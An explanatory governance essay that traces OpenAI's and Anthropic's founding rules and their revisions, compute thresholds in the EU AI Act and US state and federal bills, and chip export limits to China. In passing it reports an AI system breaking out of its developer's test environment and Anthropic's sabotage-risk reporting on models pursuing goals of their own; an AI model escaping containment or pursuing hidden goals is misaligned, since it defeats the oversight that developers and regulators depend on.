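Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI's founders did not want any one company to own AGI, which their 2018 charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The contract therefore gave Microsoft rights only to technology that was not yet AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI.

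This mattered little to Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed distant. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, and a few directors of a charity could in principle cut it off from the technology it was paying for. Microsoft and OpenAI had also struggled to define AGI. In 2023 they reportedly agreed on a test based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, which is a measure of commercial success and only a weak indicator of how powerful or dangerous a system is.

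OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their AGI clause in October 2025. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. In April 2026 the companies also agreed that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieved. The clause had probably helped OpenAI to bargain, because Microsoft had a reason to make concessions to escape it. But it no longer kept AGI out of a large company's hands, as OpenAI's founders had wanted.

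### The board's five days

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications". The law allowed them to do this, and the founders had designed the structure so that people without a financial stake could overrule the business. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

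A law firm's review attributed the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 to a breakdown of trust. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, although commentators often describe the firing as a fight between safety and profit. The new board oversaw the review, and OpenAI published only a summary of it, in March 2024.

Whatever the directors' motives, they could not run a laboratory without its staff or the computers that Microsoft supplied. The 2019 structure had contributed to this weakness. OpenAI created the capped-profit company partly to offer employees a financial stake, which gave them a strong reason to oppose the board. Each part of the design made sense separately, but the founders seem not to have considered how the parts would work together.

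### The 2025 restructuring

Investors next pressed OpenAI to become an ordinary company. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for the money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December OpenAI proposed that the non-profit give up control. Former employees and outside groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, were already examining the idea. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

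OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The two attorneys general obtained conditions before agreeing. For example, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.

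The foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion, roughly a thousand times what donors had given. In return, it gave up its claim to everything above the profit caps. Suppose the caps together came to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in total, the foundation would have received nothing under the old terms but would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the old terms but would receive $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The foundation is better off under the new terms unless payouts exceed the caps by more than about 35 per cent. It therefore gave up much of its share in the extreme outcome the caps were designed for, in exchange for more money in ordinary outcomes.

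Musk sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict left the new structure in place without settling whether it was consistent with the founders' promises.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need their help later, because it doubted that any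 company could meet the strictest standards alone.

The rules took the form of "if-then" commitments. If a model could give serious help to someone making biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and promised to pause if it could not put the required level in place in time. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It also committed to ASL-4 and above, which would be the most expensive to meet, but left them largely undefined because nobody yet knew what such models would require.

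The policy changed what Anthropic and other companies did. Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed Anthropic.

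Anthropic also loosened some requirements later. A review in October 2024 found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The second version, released the same month, extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to rush. It also changed the threshold for models that can operate and copy themselves independently. Previously, reaching that threshold would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but under the new version it would lead to more testing and preparation. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

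Two later changes came close to when a rule would have taken effect. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few employees who might steal a model added little to that danger.

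The other change concerned a threshold for models able to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, in its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) judged that its latest model had not crossed the threshold but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it removed both the threshold and the duty to publish a case.

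### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards as its own commitment, turned the stricter standards into recommendations for everybody, and dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also shown less interest in safety than Anthropic had hoped. The security needed at the highest levels was beyond any one company, and the research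 organisation RAND had judged the strictest standard "currently not possible".

Anthropic described the central difficulty as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all were careful but anyone who is careful alone loses. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore removed the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

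Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that staff had a strong incentive to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold. The company's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within about two years, and he saw no realistic way to meet the matching requirements in time without pausing, possibly for years. He also thought that rules worked best when they set ambitious but achievable targets, as the classifiers had been, and that impossible targets distorted people's priorities.

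Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed forces a delay that does a company 100 units of harm, while denying the crossing does 300 units of harm in lost trust if somebody later proves the company wrong. The company does better by denying it whenever the chance of proof is below one in three, and with ambiguous tests the chance may be far lower. If a declaration leads only to extra work that does 10 units of harm, the company does better by denying only when the chance of proof is below one in 30. Karnofsky's argument therefore makes sense, but a declaration that leads only to extra work also protects the public less than one that forces a delay.

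Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding public goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months explains how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive on closer reading. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that competitors would copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself.

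### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics said it had. Some said that employees had described the policy to them as tying the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that people had chosen jobs on that understanding. They argued that a company hasn't made a commitment if its leaders can rewrite it whenever they dislike the consequences.

Karnofsky replied that he had never considered a voluntary pause by one company a main goal. He had expected the policies to lead to regulation that would bind everyone, and early descriptions of the idea had allowed for exceptions if other developers rushed ahead. But he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

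The text partly supports him. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause to the first version, where it covered only an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but using it would have required Anthropic to press the US government to act on the danger. Anthropic didn't use the clause in February 2026, though it could have kept it until a competitor forced the choice. Karnofsky considered waiting and decided against it, mainly because the old requirements were already distorting the company's planning.

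Anthropic had also called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company had always left itself an exception, but it was in a footnote and did little to correct that description. The critics are right that outsiders had reason to rely on the promise.

### From version 3.0 to December 2026

Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in its first 29 months, then five more in less than five months, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Some of the changes added checks, while others gave the company more discretion. Version 3.1 confirmed that Anthropic could still choose to pause. Version 3.4 let it limit completely unredacted Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, though it had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. The policy's web page still listed version 3.4 as the latest when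 Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 December.

The non-binding goals have so far had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself.

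The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was harder to define. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic had to explain in April that it meant progress in AI's capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes. Under the July wording, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration seems likely.

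Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its IPO filing. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Meeting this threshold now leads to security work, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and outside review if Anthropic withholds important parts of a Risk Report. Anthropic promises to delay a model this capable only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. The declaration fits Karnofsky's view that companies will admit more when an admission has milder consequences. But Anthropic also had to tell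 investors about serious risks, so its new policy may not be the reason for the declaration.

The company was under heavy commercial pressure by then. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the original filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the share sale on 19 November was the largest ever and raised more than $81 billion.

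The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger, and declared that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers cited the dropped commitments to pause and accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

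The statement accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did give up a stricter promise about future models, but not quietly, since it announced the February rewrite and published its reasons.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he wanted it to slow down and proposed laws to make that happen. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

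This pause in general release may prove to be a costly act of restraint, but it still allows Anthropic to train models and use them in its own research, where the danger of runaway improvement would arise. The pause's value will depend on how long it lasts and what Anthropic does internally in the meantime.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also tried to get its leaders to think further ahead. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who would choose a growing share of its directors. Directors chosen by these trustees should worry less about the next quarter's revenue than directors chosen by investors. The trust had appointed a majority of the board by April 2026.

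The trust has gained some powers since the February rewrite. It can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. But the board needs only to consult the trust before changing the policy.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and that only then will the trust take over. Until then, the founders and employees can together overrule it. If this is right, the trust is weakest while the founders are making the most important early decisions, much as Pierson's argument about foundings would suggest.

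There is little public evidence that the trust has changed a decision about a model. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the trustees either accepted the change or could not prevent it. They may also have influenced decisions in private. The clearest test of the trust's influence would be a case in which the trustees opposed the founders over an expensive safety measure and won.

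### How the predictions did

Most of these events happened before anyone wrote down the five predictions, and both companies are famous partly for problems with their rules. A good match between the predictions and the events is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| Prediction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First rules mirror current rivalries | Supported by the founders' worry about Google | Unclear |
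| Numbers come apart from danger | Some support from the reported profit test for AGI | Supported by the biology tests and the repeated redefinition of the research threshold |
| Authors loosen rules that bind them, while shared rules last too long | First half supported by the profit cap; second half partly supported by the Microsoft clause | First half supported, though the release pause may count against it |
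| People find unplanned uses for the rules | Supported by the Microsoft clause as a bargaining tool | Little support, since Anthropic had hoped that its policy would shape laws |
| Revision is quickest where failure is visible and one body is responsible | Mixed; the board changed within days, but this weakened a check | Mixed; one company revised quickly, but without a visible disaster |

The prediction about rivalries is hard to judge for Anthropic. It published its policy a few months after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and a promise to pause only under certain conditions was a convenient alternative. But almost any date in 2023 would have been close to some dispute about AI. The policy also committed the company to burdens its rivals had not accepted, which counts somewhat against the prediction.

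The evidence is strongest on rules that a company can change by itself. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before the standard applied, and it dropped its research threshold two weeks after saying that it was hard to rule out having reached it. The company had reasons each time, some of them good. To pass the test proposed earlier, it also had to put an equally strong safeguard in place. Risk Reports give outsiders more information than they had before, but the reports don't stop a release.

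### Short-sightedness or changed circumstances?

OpenAI's founders could hardly have known in 2015 how much computing power advanced AI would need, because researchers had not yet shown how far models would improve with size. Their switch to a capped-profit company was mostly a response to new information. The later removal of the cap is closer to what economists call time inconsistency. In 2019 the founders expected enormous profits and promised most of them to the non-profit, then gave up that promise when investors offering money wanted it gone.

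Anthropic's case is more mixed. American politics turned against AI regulation after 2023, a change the company did not control. It had foreseen that competitors might not follow its example, since it included an escape clause from the beginning. It was mistaken about how clearly tests would reveal danger, and too hopeful that governments would act on evidence of danger. Short-sightedness doesn't explain the rewrite very well, because a company that cared only about the coming year could have kept its popular promise until a model crossed the danger threshold. But the original promise had been easy to make in 2023, when its main burdens were still several generations of models away.

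Outsiders had a say over only one of the important commitments in these histories, the non-profit's control of OpenAI. That control survived in law even though OpenAI's leaders had proposed to end it and investors wanted a conventional company. The founders gained this protection without planning it when they started a charity in 2015, because charity law gave two attorneys general the power to object ten years later.

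## Have governments' first AI rules worked out as intended?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy once its leaders agree. Governments can bind unwilling companies, but they usually need many more people's consent to write or change a rule. In 2023 they also had to define the AI models they were worried about before anyone had a reliable test of how dangerous a model was.

### Counting calculations

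American and European officials both chose the number of calculations (FLOP) used in training as a measure for regulating AI models. For a typical language model, this is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers know this figure before they start training, so regulators can impose duties on a model before anyone has used it.

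President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace this provisional threshold with a better definition. That December, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the AI Act. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists four models that had passed the European threshold by the end of 2023 and none that had passed the American one. The Americans were aiming at the next generation of models, while the Europeans also wanted to cover the best ones already in use.

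Both lines were meant to single out the few potentially dangerous systems and leave the great majority alone, as Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Researchers had not found that models become dangerous at either level.

### When models began to think for longer

In 2023 developers improved their models mostly by training them with more computation. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that also gave better answers when it used more computation to reason about each one. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much computation on an answer helps about as much as using five times as much in training.

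Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and then lets it use 10,000 times the normal computation on a hard problem. Those four tenfold increases improve performance as much as 2.8 tenfold increases in training computation. The model should therefore perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, which is well above both thresholds, but neither threshold covers it.

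The rule of thumb is rough. Longer reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. When Ord was writing, many methods stopped helping beyond a certain point, but developers were quickly raising that limit. Ord thought that OpenAI's "deep research" tool might already outperform a conventional model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically staying under the threshold.

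Regulators could also try to count the computation a model spends on answers. The same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, so regulators would have to judge how people use a model as well as how a developer made it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening, but that the computation models use in service needs separate rules.

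A fixed computation threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning projected the total computation available for AI. They assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2026 | Median forecast, end of 2028 (90% range) |
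|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 77 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 24 | 81 (45–148) |

These are forecasts of how many models will exist. The number subject to legal duties will differ, because developers may never offer some of the models in Europe and the database behind the forecasts leaves out obscure ones. Still, a threshold meant for a handful of models will probably cover dozens, many of them well behind the best.

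One remedy is a threshold that moves as models get larger. Kumar and Manning found that about 15 new models each year through 2028 would come within a factor of ten of the largest one yet trained. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues for a definition that keeps up with the technology. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but when someone trains a larger model, it can exempt an older one that is still just as dangerous.

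Governments could instead regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, as they do with banks and insurers. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends this because a computation threshold written into law may quickly go out of date. Regulating companies would work well while only a few rich ones build dangerous models, but a small company with an efficient way to build them could escape the rules.

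### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses and put strict duties on others classed as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

Member states began discussing such models later in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but ChatGPT's success made them the hardest issue in the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted binding duties, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted the companies to regulate themselves, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The compromise a few weeks later had two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright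 law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong in the stricter tier, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can add smaller models on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users. It can also raise or lower the threshold, unless the Parliament or the member states object. The negotiators had just seen a new technology make their draft outdated, and they seem to have written this part of the law so that it could be adjusted if that happened again.

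The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but the bodies writing the technical standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a wider effort to cut the burden of EU rules on business. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed that the duties would start in December 2027 for most high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The Commission's proposal did not change the 10²⁵ line.

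The part of the law that the Commission planned from the beginning is therefore running more than a year late, while the part that negotiators improvised started on time. The improvised part was easier to put into effect, so its timely start doesn't show that it was better designed. One EU office supervises a small number of model developers, whereas the high-risk rules depend on standards for many industries and on authorities in 27 countries. Still, the difference suggests that the time spent drafting a law is a poor predictor of how smoothly it will work.

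### The number that outlived its order

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules but never completed them, so the order produced little of the regular reporting it was meant to produce.

Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP did much better. California legislators had already used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them. Critics objected that the threshold could catch routine models while missing smaller ones trained more efficiently, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which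 uses the same threshold.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers above the threshold to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Illinois legislators then borrowed from both laws and added an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies, as Fortune (2026) reported before the governor signed the bill. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

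Pierson's first premise describes this kind of copying. The 2023 order set 10²⁶ FLOP as a stopgap, and two years later that number had become the respectable choice for a state legislator who wanted to regulate advanced AI. Using the same number across laws helps developers, who can work out once which laws apply to them. But legislators kept it after several people, including the governor who signed SB 53, had explained what was wrong with it. California at least asks its technology department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions.

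### Who gets to regulate?

Meanwhile, in 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have blocked most state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concluded that any later attempt to block state laws would need to offer some federal policy in exchange.

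Trump next tried to pressure the states with an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold federal money from those whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with getting several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to withdraw or narrow legislation. The order did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

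In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed the kind of exchange the institute had described. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would also have created federal duties similar to those in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still have enforced them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. He called the override a "generational mistake" because it would turn the states' minimum standards into a maximum for the whole country. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society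 and labour all opposed the draft.

The representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Several of their reasons concerned the situation that summer. In the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters said he wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", and Suhas Subramanyam said he wanted a bill that could pass before the current Congress ends. Erin Houchin mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

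### What the FRONTIER Act would fix in place

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting computation used for further training but not for generating answers. Developers with substantial revenue and spending on AI would have to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors. At least every six months, licensed outside bodies would also judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks were good enough. These reviews address a weakness in laws that only require a company to follow its own policy, since the company can comply by writing an undemanding one.

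The official in charge would have to review the line every two years but could only raise it. The bill requires the official to cover models that present catastrophic risk and to account for advances in efficiency. But if better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the official could not lower the line to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law. The sponsors evidently worried more about burdening small developers than about missing an efficient one. Representative Scott Franklin promised in the announcement that the bill would affect only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

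The time limits are also uneven. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The override of state laws had a three-year limit in June but has no expiry date in the July bill. A permanent override stops states from trying something better, the way Saskatchewan did with hospital insurance, though developers can reasonably say that a national standard is little use to them if it may vanish in three years.

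Another clause would make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Terry Moe's concept of political uncertainty explains such a clause well. The clause would protect developers from a future government that wanted stricter rules, but it would equally constrain a government facing a danger the sponsors had not imagined.

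### After the midterms

Congress had not passed the bill when it recessed for the November elections. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would do nothing about AI before the elections, except perhaps act on electricity costs. Senators from both parties were negotiating a separate safety bill that month. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes those talks largely to one researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

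The Democrats then won both chambers. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing and a narrower override of state laws. By 1 December Congresswoman Trahan was rewriting the bill. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) wrote that strong transparency rules had once seemed the best anyone could hope for in a Republican Congress and were now "table stakes". The new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest developers, make companies report near misses, and let the government order corrections or pause a model.

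Trump can veto any of this. With 56 senators, the Democrats would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes that the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law. Londono's earlier Cato article, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (October 2026), argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects states to keep different rules even if Congress agrees on a federal standard.

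The technology changed between July and December, but the election made a much bigger difference. If the Republicans had kept the House, Trahan would probably still be defending the July text. So a law passed in 2026 might have differed from one passed in 2027 on who may pause a model and whether states may regulate, and those choices could last for decades.

### Chips built to fit the rule

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, to slow China's development of AI for military use. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, made by the American company Nvidia, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

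About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power, with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for link speed and tightened the one for processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a new threshold of 2,400. The H20 was much weaker at training models but had more and faster memory than Nvidia's best chip of the previous year. Memory is very important when a model is producing answers, so the H20 became more valuable once models began to reason for longer. The shift to longer reasoning weakened both the chip limits and the training thresholds.

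The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and then let sales resume that summer, in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip.

These limits have been of some use. Slower links make it harder to combine thousands of chips, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the shortage of advanced chips, not money. But the officials who wrote the 2022 rule seem to have expected manufacturers to accept that certain products were off limits, and Nvidia instead designed new chips to stay within the numbers. A chipmaker with a large market at stake can redesign a product in months. AI developers have so far had less reason to redesign a training run to avoid a threshold that mostly triggers paperwork. They will have more reason if Congress attaches costly delays to 10²⁶ FLOP.

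### Rules that nobody has adopted yet

Some founders are still proposing rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei set out the laws he wants for frontier developers. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing, host independent evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

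The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that established companies would be using regulation to keep out competitors. The plan's merits don't depend on Amodei's motives, but the objection is worth testing. Outside testing costs a rich company a smaller share of its income than a poor one. But the waiting period would mainly burden the leading companies, which include Anthropic.

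The waiting period would also need a definition of "much stronger", and faster progress would give evaluators more to examine in the same number of days. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises similar doubts about proposals to pause self-improving AI. Lorica asks whether a pause would cover a coding tool that improves a training programme, and who would decide whether a model was safe enough to help build its successor. Lorica is generally wary of new regulation, but supporters of a waiting period would have to answer the same questions to make it enforceable.

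The United States and China are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

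Neither government has accepted a duty that would require it to give anything up. A supporter of the talks can reply that officials who already meet regularly could agree on details faster after a frightening accident. A sceptic can argue that each government may later describe the unwritten promise in whatever way suits it. The incident channel is the most useful part so far, because both countries gain from it even if they trust each other very little.

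### The five predictions

| Prediction | EU AI Act | US state and federal AI rules | Chip export limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rules mirror current rivalries | Supported by the 2023 dispute over European developers | Strongly supported by the fight over state laws | Weak support, since the rivalry with China was already old |
| Numbers come apart from danger | Partly supported | Partly supported | Strongly supported |
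| Authors loosen rules that bind them, while shared rules last too long | First half doesn't apply; second half contradicted on the high-risk duties | Unclear, since a new president revoked the 2023 order | First half supported by the renewed chip sales |
| People find unplanned uses for the rules | Little evidence yet | Some support, since a stopgap number became a legal standard | Supported by Nvidia's use of the limits as a design target |
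| Revision is quickest where failure is visible and one body is responsible | Mixed | Too early to judge | Supported by the changes of 2023 |

The evidence only partly supports the prediction about numbers, because the leading developers' newest models almost certainly exceed both training-compute thresholds. The thresholds therefore still identify the companies that matter most. They are already less good at exempting everyone else, and Ord's argument gives a reason to expect dangerous models below them. But nobody has yet shown that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP caused a disaster that the law would have prevented had it covered the model.

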